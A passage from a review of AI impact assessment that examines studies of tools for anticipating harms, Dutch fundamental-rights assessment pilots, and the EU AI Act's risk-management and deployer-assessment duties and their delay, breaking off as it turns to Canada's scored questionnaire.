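People who volunteer for a study about AI harms are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) sought out people with less interest in responsible AI (RAI). In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology company that had RAI templates, training and a governance team that coached people through both. The data scientists mostly ignored these. One filled in a design template but skipped the parts on fairness. Another team completed its templates after the work was finished, to show clients that it had complied. When a data scientist was asked about possible concerns with a project, they immediately answered that there were none.

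Nahar and colleagues thought that such people had heard too many news stories about biased algorithms that had nothing to do with their own work, so they had a language model write short stories about each participant's project. In one sample story, an AI that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

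To get stories like this, the system lists types of harm and looks for stakeholders a designer might forget. It then writes a story for each combination, rewrites the predictable ones, and keeps the two most severe. For comparison, the researchers generated ordinary stories of the same length from a single simple instruction.

The experiment was advertised as a study of evaluating machine learning in general, and people with a strong interest in responsible AI were screened out. Each of the 29 participants assessed one of their own projects twice, for a different kind of unfairness each time. They all did the first assessment without stories. For the second, some read two ordinary stories and the rest read two of the "sticky" ones.

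| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first task (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Nahar and colleagues write in their introduction that sticky stories led people to spend ten times more time identifying harms. That figure presumably compares the second task with the first, because readers of sticky stories spent twice as long on the second task as readers of ordinary ones. That is still a large difference for people who didn't much want to take part.

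Because the task without stories always came first, comparing the two tasks mixes the effect of the stories with the effects of practice and fatigue. The comparison between the two kinds of story is more reliable, since both groups had the same practice. It suggests that a generic example barely helps a reluctant designer think of harms, while a startling one about their own product helps a fair amount, although the total was still only two or three harms each.

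The system selects stories for severity and surprise but not for likelihood, a drawback that the counts don't measure. In a separate test, 99% of the sticky stories were rated severe, against 68% of the ordinary ones, but fewer were relevant (89% against 98%), and the researchers admit that some were overly dramatic. A designer who focuses on the lift may neglect a less dramatic but far more common problem.

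### Brainstorming in teams

All these participants worked alone, but impact assessment usually involves several people. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) held ten workshops with 54 people. Participants met in teams of four to seven and imagined that they worked for the company behind an AI product. Six teams considered a chatbot for companionship and emotional support, and the other four considered a system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate transplants.

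Govers and colleagues wanted teams to consider benefits as well as harms, unlike the makers of Farsight. Each team used one of three methods to generate possible effects, sort them into benefits and risks, add related ones, and then propose mitigations, which are measures that make a harm less likely or less severe.

The Futures Wheel is a method for tracing chains of consequences. The team writes a trend in the middle of a board, such as "Chatbot companions will become mainstream", and asks what happens next. An answer goes into the first ring only if everyone finds it plausible. The team then asks the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, and again for a third. For example, the first ring might include lonely people chatting to a companion late at night, the second fewer of them ringing their friends, and the third friends who stop expecting a call. The team decides later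 whether each effect is good or bad, so that it doesn't look only for harms.

In Empathy Mapping, the team imagines a particular person and writes down what they see, say, do, hear, think and feel about the product. Each team chose two characters, one they found easy to relate to and one they didn't. For the chatbot, the second might be a 75-year-old widower whose daughter keeps telling him to stop talking to his phone. The exercise draws attention to details of a person's life that a list of "stakeholders" would leave out. But it also lets a team feel it has understood the widower without having met anyone like him, so ISO's warning about experts who put themselves in a distant user's place applies here too.

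The third method, free brainstorming on a blank board, served as the comparison. Only chatbot teams used it.

Five raters scored each idea, from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI several times a week. Their agreement was reasonably good, with an overall Kendall's W of 0.71. This isn't directly comparable with Farsight's kappas, because W measures how similarly raters rank things. Five raters answering at random would also produce a W of about 0.2.

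Govers and colleagues report that the two structured methods, Empathy Mapping and the Futures Wheel, had a clear advantage over free brainstorming on the chatbot. The plausibility ratings support this only for Empathy Mapping, whose risks scored 4.03 out of 5, against 3.72 for free brainstorming. The Futures Wheel's risks scored 3.69 in the first ring, 3.55 in the second and 3.32 in the third.

A decline from ring to ring is to be expected, because each ring adds another guess. It isn't obviously a failing if the purpose is to find unexpected effects, since those tend to sound implausible beforehand. On the kidney system, teams wrote 54 risks with Empathy Mapping and only 34 with the Futures Wheel, but the raters considered the wheel's first-ring risks more severe (3.95 against 3.30). The choice of method therefore depends on whether a company wants a long list of risks or wants to find the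 worst outcomes.

### What an AI assistant added

Half of the teams had an AI assistant in a sidebar next to their shared board. It used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, so its performance is weak evidence of what current models could do. It could suggest an effect or a mitigation, hint at a neglected area, sort ideas into groups, or look up real incidents. The final version helped only when someone asked. An earlier version had interrupted teams every few minutes with its own ideas, and one participant in the trial sessions called it "patronising".

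| Number of ideas | Chatbot, no AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney, no AI | Kidney, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas. They listed more than twice as many benefits, a fifth more risks and 44% more mitigations. On average, raters also considered the ideas somewhat more plausible, probable and consequential, both overall and within each category. Plausibility ratings rose most for mitigations, from 3.31 to 3.94 out of 5, compared with 3.82 to 4.08 for benefits and 3.56 to 3.86 for risks. Originality ratings hardly changed.

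The extra benefits are relevant to the part of NIST's claim about positive impacts. Without AI, the chatbot teams listed nearly three risks for every benefit, although their instructions covered both. People assessing impacts apparently tend to focus on harms even when nobody tells them to, and the assistant, which had a button for benefits, partly corrected this. For a lonely person who might find some comfort in a chatbot, identifying that benefit may be as important as identifying another risk.

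The kidney results are harder to interpret. Govers and colleagues write that the assistant helped these teams produce 22% more impacts, but the totals in their results are 138 and 98, an increase of 41%. The 22% figure matches the increase in benefits alone (33 against 27). They may have meant only benefits, but they don't say so, and their equivalent figure for the chatbot covers benefits, risks and mitigations together. Risks increased by only four, whereas mitigations doubled.

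The teams with AI did not have much better ideas about kidneys than the teams without it. Only three of 18 comparisons between them showed a significant difference. The teams with AI listed risks that were more specific to the system and mitigations that were more effective, but their benefits were less specific. With that many comparisons, about one would look significant by chance.

Govers and colleagues conclude that AI amplifies the expertise a team already has. Nearly anyone can judge a suggestion about a companion chatbot, but telling a serious problem with a kidney allocation rule from a trivial one takes some knowledge of transplants, and most members of the kidney teams worked or studied in computing. This conclusion is plausible and would explain why the assistant added quantity without much quality. It would also mean that prompts help least where mistakes do the most harm, unless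 the company brings in a nephrologist and preferably some patients.

Govers and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the assistant. Across both products, that would be fewer than 95 of the teams' 380 ideas. The assisted teams produced 119 more ideas than the others, so at least 24 of the extra ideas came from people, either because the assistant got them thinking or because those teams were more productive anyway.

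The researchers also noticed that the AI's risks were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while the risks people came up with themselves were more about society and the long term. Farsight's participants had roughly the same focus on the model before they had any help. When time ran short, one participant in the researchers' study said, the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

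The chatbot teams with AI also finished the exercise less anxious and more confident that they could assess risks. They were more comfortable with using the chatbot themselves or recommending it to a friend (2.74 out of 5, against 1.97), even though they had just listed more risks than the other teams. They had also listed more benefits and remedies, so perhaps their greater comfort was justified. But a remedy protects no one until someone implements it, and an exercise that reassures designers before then could make a launch easier when it should be harder.

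### One team per condition

The ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and AI help, six for the chatbot and four for the kidney system, so only one team tried each combination. If the team that used the Futures Wheel with AI on the chatbot happened to include two unusually inventive people, their ideas would count as evidence that the AI assistant helped.

Pooling the methods helps only a little, because it still compares only three chatbot teams with AI to three without. There are 20 ways to split six teams into these two groups, and in two of them the three most productive teams end up together. So even if the assistant had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that every team in one group had more ideas than every team in the other. For the kidney system, with two teams in each group, the chance would be one in three.

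Govers and colleagues report much stronger statistical significance than this, often p < 0.001. They calculate it by analysing the ratings of individual ideas, with the method and the presence of AI as predictors. But ideas from the same team are not independent. Five people working together build on each other's suggestions, share blind spots and write in a similar style, so 242 ideas from three teams provide much weaker evidence than 242 ideas from 242 teams.

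The teams also differed in size. Fourteen people worked on the kidney system with AI and 11 without it, so the increase in ideas falls from 41% to about 11% when counted per person. For the chatbot, with 15 people against 14, it falls from 48% to 39%. Output doesn't grow in proportion to team size, so these figures overcorrect, but they show how easily the kidney result could shrink.

The chatbot results give some reason to think the assistant helps with familiar products. The contrast between the two products is much less certain because it compares two differences, each based on a handful of teams. A few transplant nurses in one of the kidney teams might have reversed it. Participants' comments about working with the assistant are less affected by this problem. Teams consistently wanted to come up with their own ideas first and use the AI when they got stuck, and a company could adopt that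 practice even if it doubted all of the percentages.

### Getting the findings to someone who decides

Designers who notice a problem often have to persuade someone else to act on it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better document would help. Their card describes a system's benefits, its risks and their mitigations, and the data and models it uses, in plain language and a compact layout. They compared the card with a conventional impact assessment report that covered the same content in more detail.

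The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that recognises customers' faces at the checkout and one that reads number plates in the car park. They got the card for one system and the report for the other. After reading about each system, they wrote an email for or against it. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and members of the public wrote to whoever had installed the system.

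| | Email quality with report (out of 5) | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The card did much better in every group. Two of the authors scored the emails without knowing which document each writer had read, and agreed 85% of the time before they discussed the rest. Their scoring somewhat favoured the card, because a good email had to make a clear recommendation and cover things like risks, benefits and mitigations. The card has a labelled section for each of these, so a reader could do well by working down the page.

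Bogucka and colleagues wanted to counter the tendency to discuss AI's risks and forget its benefits, and their card gives both about equal prominence. Since the researchers supplied all the risks and benefits, their experiment didn't test whether designers would discover any themselves. It also doesn't show that decisions improved, because an email could score 5 whether it recommended or opposed face recognition at the checkout, as long as the writer argued well.

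Brevity also has a drawback. One developer felt that "there may be something missing in the big picture". A card can only include what its author noticed, and its neat layout may make it look more complete than it is. Bogucka and colleagues don't see the card as a replacement for the full report. Still, an ethics committee will probably learn more from reading a card than from a full report it doesn't finish.

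### From noticing to changing something

None of these experiments observed a company redesigning, delaying or dropping a product. In the Farsight study, several participants volunteered what they would do about the toxicity classifier, such as letting people appeal when it removes their comments, and one said they would reconsider continuing with it. The only designer in the paper who abandons a project is the fictional teacher with the essay tool.

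Her case also shows what a harms-only tool can miss. She is the only English teacher at an under-resourced school and can't keep up with the marking. After exploring the tree, she decides that the harms outweigh the convenience for her, and stops. Her students might have preferred impersonal feedback this week to personal feedback next month, but Farsight's tree has no branch for that possible benefit.

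Some participants were frustrated that Farsight did not help them fix the harms it raised. One said they felt anxious because they could do little about the misuses they now knew of. Another worried that people have a limited "empathy quota" and that warnings without remedies might use it up. Wang and colleagues later added links to safety resources.

RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), a more recent tool, matches a new product with past incidents and suggests mitigations as well as scenarios. Farsight's users had complained that some of the incidents it found had little to do with their application, so RiskLens compares products and incidents by eight explicit features, including the technology, the setting and the intended users, as well as by the wording of their descriptions. In a study of RiskLens, 21 people familiar with AI considered a broader range of risks and relied more on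 evidence from incidents to justify their judgements.

They also told the researchers what the comparison had left out, including vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the laws that apply in a given place. Tang and colleagues added 13 such features. Much of what the tool had lacked was context, and its makers learned this by asking people, which is a reason for product teams to consult people too. After the change, a language model rated the system's suggestions above a simpler method's in 91.4% of comparisons. These ratings measured how relevant the incidents were and did not assess the safety of any product.

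The evidence on changed designs is perhaps still developing. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026) describes a set of cards that pair values with possible harms, a library of AI capabilities, and a map for showing where values conflict. Designers use them while they are still deciding what to make. According to the paper, the toolkit helped designers both anticipate unintended harms and revise their concepts more substantially before these became fixed. Because the cards start from values, designers consider what a product should achieve as well as what might go wrong. However, concepts are easy to revise because they don't yet have customers, a launch date or commitments to the board.

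Nahar and colleagues came closest to studying what designers do at work after a session. Their participants assessed real projects, so a good idea in the session could lead to a change in an actual system. One participant said that filtering harmful comments out of the training data would be easy and that they would be motivated to do it. Another realised that human evaluators were important for their project and that the team had never used any.

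Two months later, the researchers surveyed participants about whether they had changed anything in their projects or discussed responsible AI with colleagues. They acknowledge that the survey cannot establish long-term effects. It also relied on participants' own accounts, given to researchers who were obviously interested in the answer. Attributing a change to the sticky stories would require comparing the later project records of people who read them with those of people who read ordinary stories, and most companies would be reluctant to share such records.

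## Dutch rights assessments and the EU AI Act

Since 2021, Dutch public bodies have been using the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), a long list of questions about their algorithms that Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. Using it is voluntary, although in 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives asked the government to make it compulsory before authorities use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. The European Union has since written a shorter assessment of the same kind into law, but nobody has to complete one before December 2027.

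### Four parts and sixteen roles

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations published the English edition, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms*, in 2022. In Part 1, the team writes down the problem, the objective, the public values at stake and the legal basis, and explains why the problem needs an algorithm. Part 2 covers the data and how the algorithm works. Part 3 covers which decisions staff will base on the output, how those decisions will affect citizens, and whether the algorithm would still work in a different setting, such as a neighbourhood with a different population. Part 4 deals with fundamental rights.

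Early in the assessment, the team ranks the public values that prompted the project, such as security or efficient use of resources, and then lists the values that may suffer. The ministry wants objectives concrete enough to check later, and gives the example of saving enough work to cut four full-time posts.

The ministry lists sixteen roles that might take part, from data scientist to communications specialist. The project leader, a legal adviser and a domain expert (someone who knows the field in which the organisation will use the algorithm) attend throughout. A citizen panel or interest group may help to define the problem and discuss the effects, but for Part 4 the ministry lists only the three who attend throughout. Citizens can therefore have a say in what the algorithm is for, but not in whether that purpose outweighs their rights. The ACLU made much the same complaint about NIST.

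### Following one question

Under question 3.3.2, the team names the risks of stigmatisation, discrimination and other harm to citizens, and says how it will deal with them. The ministry supplies a fictional case about an algorithm that predicts social security fraud, with brief sample answers for Part 4. The town, conversation and figures below are also fictional.

The town pays benefits to 10,000 people and can investigate 500 of them a year. Caseworkers currently choose roughly at random and find fraud in 10% of cases, so they catch 50 people and investigate 450 who have done nothing wrong. The data scientist's tests suggest that the algorithm would raise the success rate to 14%. The town would catch 70 people, and investigators would go through the bank statements of 20 fewer innocent people.

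The legal adviser asks who the 500 would be. People born abroad make up a fifth of the town's claimants but half of those the algorithm selects. The data scientist answers that the data do not include country of birth. The domain expert points out that the algorithm gives weight to irregular wages and frequent changes of address, which are more common among recent migrants. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination, where a criterion that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. If fraud is equally common among the selected people in both groups, the figures are as follows.

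| Innocent people investigated each year | Current method | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 90 | 215 |
| Born in the Netherlands | 360 | 215 |
| Total | 450 | 430 |

A team that looked only at the bottom row would see an improvement.

The team takes this finding into Part 4, where it names the right at stake, checks which laws apply (here, the General Equal Treatment Act) and gives the interference a colour rating. The ministry explains the colours with Covid-19 measures. A full lockdown with fines is red, a partial one is yellow, and a duty to notify the authorities of an event is green. The ministry's sample answers rate the fraud algorithm red because it would send investigators to certain groups sooner and could strongly stigmatise them.

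The colour determines how good the remaining answers have to be. For a red interference, the town needs rigorous evidence that the algorithm will achieve its objectives, and a single test showing a rise from 10% to 14% might not be enough. The town also has to consider other means, such as clearer forms for reporting a change of income. If the town adds a safeguard, it repeats the steps to see whether the interference becomes less serious.

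Finally, the team decides whether the objectives are important enough to justify the harm that remains. The ministry's sample answer is no, because even with safeguards the benefits do not outweigh the stigma. The same algorithm passes with a green rating on the right to an effective remedy. Unlike Canada's questionnaire for automated decisions, the FRAIA has no total score, so this pass cannot make up for the failure.

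The ministry accepts that there are no hard criteria for this weighing. Two conscientious teams could reach different conclusions from the 90 and the 215, as people may well do about Amsterdam's real welfare-fraud model. But both teams would have had to find those numbers first and compare them with the benefits.

### The fifteen pilots

In 2023 the ministry had Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, the government's pool of IT specialists, guide organisations through the FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen pilots. Eight were in municipalities: two in The Hague and one each in Almere, Assen, Enschede, Haarlem, Den Bosch and Veenendaal. The provinces of North Brabant and South Holland took part, as did the Tax and Customs Administration, the Education Inspectorate, the Marechaussee (a military police force) and the digital services agency Logius.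 The Open State Foundation, the only participant outside government, had not finished its pilot when the report came out. The algorithms concerned social services, public order, transport and ecology, among other things.

The standard format was five hours of discussion, usually over two or three days, with a short intake interview beforehand and an evaluation afterwards. A facilitator asked the group the questions, and a minute-taker typed the answers into the document on a shared screen so that people could correct them. Straatman told Government.nl (2024) that the facilitator can be an insider but must be objective, and so should not be the team's own project manager.

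Between three and twenty people attended each session. In overcrowded sessions, a small group led the discussion while the rest were merely present, and one participant said they had been told to come but didn't really understand why. Some organisations sent only the people needed to answer the questions, so nobody was there to ask critical ones. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight participants.

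Participants who had been sceptical were "always positively surprised afterwards", according to the evaluation. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles made decisions and said they had a better understanding of why rights and ethics were worth discussing. When an outside developer attended, officials learned more about how their own algorithm worked. One participant said the process had revealed things the organisation needed to act on, some of them beyond the project.

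They also found it slow. Some questions seemed irrelevant or ambiguous, and organisations often couldn't tell when an answer was good enough. External developers said they would have to charge their clients for the extra time. The document's length also put people off, although Straatman told Government.nl that about three quarters of its 95 pages were explanation.

The ministry also had difficulty recruiting organisations for the pilots. It first invited only municipalities, but too few applied, and it still struggled to fill the places after opening the pilots to other bodies. Some organisations had no staff to spare. Others were unsure whether the technology they had in mind was an algorithm, which suggests that a fair number of systems are never assessed.

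Straatman and colleagues also report a concern that staff may simply write what they think the FRAIA requires if their organisation treats it as a hurdle to clear before launch. In the evaluation, a finding of disproportionate harm is therefore a reason to revise or stop the algorithm, but a favourable finding does not mean that the organisation should go ahead.

### Whether any algorithm changed

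The evaluation does not identify any algorithm that an organisation changed or stopped because of a pilot. At most, it mentions that some teams found no interference with fundamental rights but did find ethical problems so serious that they had to review the case with the people responsible. It does not report what those people decided.

This lack of reported changes is weak evidence that nothing changed, because the pilots were not designed to track changes. Utrecht's facilitators normally had no access to the completed documents, and the report does not identify which organisation gave which feedback. Participants answered a questionnaire about what they had learned and what they planned to do with the results, but they did so at the last session or in a later online meeting, and the evaluation describes no follow-up. Almost all the organisations had also brought an algorithm they had already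 built or were using, so they had mostly passed the stage at which Selbst says changes are still easy.

The pilots offer some evidence that people noticed things, all of it from participants' own feedback. The organisations volunteered, received expert guidance and gave their opinions to the people who had guided them. Utrecht University wrote the tool, co-wrote the evaluation and offers a course for FRAIA trainers. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that relying on volunteers probably made the feedback more positive, and that organisations were less likely to volunteer a very controversial algorithm. Feedback from sceptics who were won over is slightly stronger evidence, because in some organisations only the person who had arranged the pilot was keen on it.

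### What the completed forms contain

In a study commissioned by the ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined completed assessments instead of asking only for opinions. The ministry invited dozens of organisations, and five supplied a total of ten assessments, each with 57 questions. The researchers judged whether each of the 570 answers addressed its question and gave reasons. They could not check whether the answers were true.

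| Share of answers | Complete | Adequate but brief | Incomplete | Not rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1: purpose | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| Part 2: data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| Part 3: use and effects | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| Part 4: fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten assessments were good. The other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. Three assessments did not make clear what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve. Some teams answered a question about the quality of their data by naming who checks it. Several teams wrote "very open" when asked how open they could be about the algorithm.

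Officials found the time and place of an algorithm's use easier to describe than other context, such as its effects on citizens. All ten assessments had a complete answer on when the organisation would use the algorithm. Four had an incomplete answer on its effects on citizens, often because officials described the effects on their own organisation. In Part 4, the weakest answers were usually about necessity, because teams had not looked at alternatives or safeguards.

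Interviewees said that discussions of rights sometimes moved quickly to how the algorithm would help. Blijden and colleagues warn that the final weighing can then favour the organisation's benefits. The unaided chatbot teams in the workshops by Govers and colleagues focused more on risks. Officials may judge an algorithm more generously because they already have it and would like to keep it. Asking about benefits as well as harms, as NIST's claim implies, therefore brings its own bias unless the team also says who receives the benefits, since time saved in a department may not help any claimants.

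All five organisations said the FRAIA had started an ethical conversation that had happened much less or not at all before. Blijden and colleagues conclude that a discussion can be useful even if the resulting document is poor. That is plausible, but an official who missed the discussion has only the document to go by, and some interviewees did not know whom it was for or how it should inform a decision.

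The researchers also asked whether any organisation had completed an assessment and concluded that it could not use the algorithm. Their report does not give the answers, though no other question in the study bears so directly on whether decisions changed. Interviewees did say that an assessment has more impact during development, and that assessing algorithms already in use felt like overdue maintenance.

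### The 2026 version

The ministry published a shorter Dutch version in February 2026, too late for that evaluation to cover it. Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), an official notice, says the update draws on user feedback and fits the new EU requirement. The explanations are now in a separate document, as Straatman had suggested.

Teams using the new version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), answer separate questions about the good and bad effects on each group of people. They also consider unintended side effects on other algorithms or work processes, and "function creep", the use of an algorithm for purposes other than the original one. One question covers wider effects such as declining trust in public institutions, and another is for any concern the team has not yet discussed properly.

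The form's question about risks mistakenly refers the team to its list of public values that the algorithm may help, and the question about benefits refers to the list of values it may harm. A team will probably notice, but anyone who follows the references literally will look for risks in the wrong list.

The biggest change is a closing part in which the team sets out the interests the algorithm serves and those it damages. The team then writes advice on whether to use the algorithm and on what conditions. The responsible official or politician makes the decision and must consciously accept or reject any remaining risks. This connects the discussion to a decision more firmly than before. Gerards and colleagues say the assessment can still be difficult for general-purpose AI. A public body usually cannot find out what data an outside supplier used to train such a model, and the model may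 not have one clear purpose to assess.

### What developers must foresee under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turns some of these questions into legal duties. The strictest apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. The Act calls the developer a "provider" if it puts the system on the market under its own name. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell into it, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

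Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must then estimate how serious these risks are, and do the same for risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Where it can, it must remove or reduce risks through design before relying on controls or instructions to customers. It must also consider what its customers are likely to know, the context in which they will probably use the system, and whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups.

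Article 9 is firmer than NIST's framework because the provider has to act on what it finds. It is also narrower, because the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, leaving out the benefits that NIST includes in its definition. A provider that overlooked a large group of people who could benefit from its product would not breach the article.

The AI Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary, predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Since the intended purpose includes the conditions in the provider's instructions, ignoring those conditions can count as misuse even without malice. For example, if the vendor of the rail company's ranking tool tells screeners to read every application, a rushed screener who reads only the top ten is misusing the tool in a predictable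 way. So is a manager who uses the scores to decide promotions.

The test is what a provider could reasonably have foreseen, so it can't defend itself by saying that the misuse never occurred to it. Once a prompting tool like Farsight can suggest in seconds that an employer might screen applicants with a toxicity classifier, it may gradually become harder for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen such a use.

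Moderating a forum is not a high-risk use, so the classifier's developer has no Article 9 duty to consider what an employer might do with it. An employer that turns it into a hiring tool generally becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. It is fair to give the employer these duties, but doing so leaves a gap because the employer is the party least likely to know the classifier's error rates.

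Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If fifty employers in one city buy the same screening tool and all reject the same nurse, no single vendor can do much about it, and the article may not require any vendor to consider it.

### What deployers must assess under Article 27

Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. Blijden and colleagues list the six elements the assessment must contain. The table applies them, with invented answers, to a city council that wants to use the ranking tool for its own vacancies.

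| Required element | What the council might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | Staff see the ranking before choosing whom to interview |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Two years, for about 40 vacancies a year |
| The groups of people it is likely to affect | Applicants, including those with career breaks or foreign qualifications |
| The specific risks of harm to those groups, given the provider's information | A strong applicant with a five-year gap ranks 60th, and nobody reads the application |
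| How people will oversee the system | A screener reads one in ten low-ranked applications, chosen at random |
| What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | The head of HR can suspend the tool, and applicants can ask for a fresh review |

The council then reports the results to the national market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products, but does not need the authority's approval to go ahead. Article 27 also does not require the council to list benefits, compare alternatives or decide whether the tool is worth having. A council using the Dutch assessment would have to do all three, so a public body that does only the legal minimum will ask fewer questions than the volunteers did in 2023.

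The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Most other private companies are exempt. A supermarket chain could rank far more applicants than the council without assessing the effect on their rights under Article 27, although its vendor would still have to comply with Article 9. The exemption also covers AI that helps to run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, and AI that counts as high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product.

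In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. This would suit Dutch municipalities that buy the same algorithm, and Straatman and colleagues suggest exploring something similar. However, a town could also copy a description of another town's residents. The deployer must update anything that has changed, but it can only do so if it notices the difference.

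### Catching what nobody foresaw

The Act also requires post-market monitoring to address risks that nobody foresaw. Under Article 72, a provider must collect and analyse data from customers or other sources on how its high-risk system performs throughout its life. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI. Deployers must also monitor the system and warn the provider if they find a risk. Providers must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, to the authorities. The provider uses what it learns in its Article 9 process, where it can address risks missing from the original list.

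This monitoring should work reasonably well for failures that leave a trace, such as a ranking tool that crashes or gives every nurse a score of zero. It will work less well for the applicant in 60th place. She doesn't know where she ranked, the screener never saw her application, and the vendor's data show that the customer filled the vacancy on time. The vendor would learn of the problem only if somebody guessed where to look and read a sample of low-ranked applications, as the council in the table does.

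This monitoring is meant to check that a system continues to comply with the Act. If the tool turned out to help people without degrees get interviews they would never have got before, the vendor would welcome the result, but the Act would give it no particular reason to study the effect or extend it to other employers.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law intended to simplify how the Act takes effect, moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the law on July 24, 2026, and it took effect on July 27, six days before the first original deadline. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package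 on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary from a Slovenian regulator, says the risk-based approach remains and the main changes concern deadlines, supervisory authorities' powers and legal clarity.

The strongest reason for waiting was that the supporting documents were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had not finished the Act's risk management standard when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Providers that follow an officially recognised standard can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. Without one, each company has to decide for itself what "reasonably foreseeable" means, without knowing whether the regulator will agree. ISO and IEC's existing guidance on AI risk is not an obvious substitute, because it starts from an organisation's objectives, whereas Article 9 concerns harm to people.

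Article 27 has a similar gap. The Commission's AI Office is supposed to supply a template questionnaire but was still developing it in February 2026, according to Blijden and colleagues. Their findings also partly support the case for delay. Most of the five organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. A legal deadline in August might have led to many assessments like the six weak ones.

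Politics may have been another reason. Karathanasis (2026), in *The FRIA in EU AI Act*, notes that the rights assessment survived industry pressure to abolish it, and takes this as a sign of how important it has become. Anyone who thinks the assessment is worth doing would prefer a later duty to none. Karathanasis adds that the Omnibus requires cross-references between this assessment and the one for data protection, which may reduce the duplication that Dutch officials complained about.

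The first argument against the delay is that it leaves people affected by high-risk systems with less protection. For sixteen more months, a benefits office can introduce such a system without an Article 27 assessment, and a vendor can sell one without following Article 9. Some of those systems may remain exempt for longer. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, high-risk systems already on the market at the starting date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A later starting date allows more systems to qualify for that exception.

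Waiting may not produce better assessments either. The Dutch organisations said that doing assessments had made them more aware of the issues, and some had begun to recruit data ethicists. The American deadline of April 2026 at least prompted many federal agencies to complete their forms. Organisations that have been putting off assessments can now justify waiting until late 2027.

On balance, the delay is easier to defend for Article 9 than for Article 27. If a vendor guesses wrong about the standard, it may have to redesign its product, which is expensive and might keep a useful system off the market. A city council doesn't need a technical standard to write down whom its hiring tool could harm and how the council would respond. Article 27's six elements have been in the law since 2024, and Dutch councils already have a questionnaire that covers them.

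## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canada's federal government uses a score to make the kind of judgement that Dutch officials reach by discussion. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, its staff must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire. Their answers add up to a score that places the system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties.

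The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, a central agency that sets rules for other departments, maintains the questionnaire. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in April 2019, and new systems have had to comply since April 2020. The scoring rules are in the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide last updated in May 2026.

Departments complete the questionnaire at least twice, once at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch to check that the answers describe the system they actually built. They must publish the second set of results in English and French before launch, then review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's reason for the reviews is that nobody can fully anticipate the risks of automated decisions during development.

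### Which systems need an assessment

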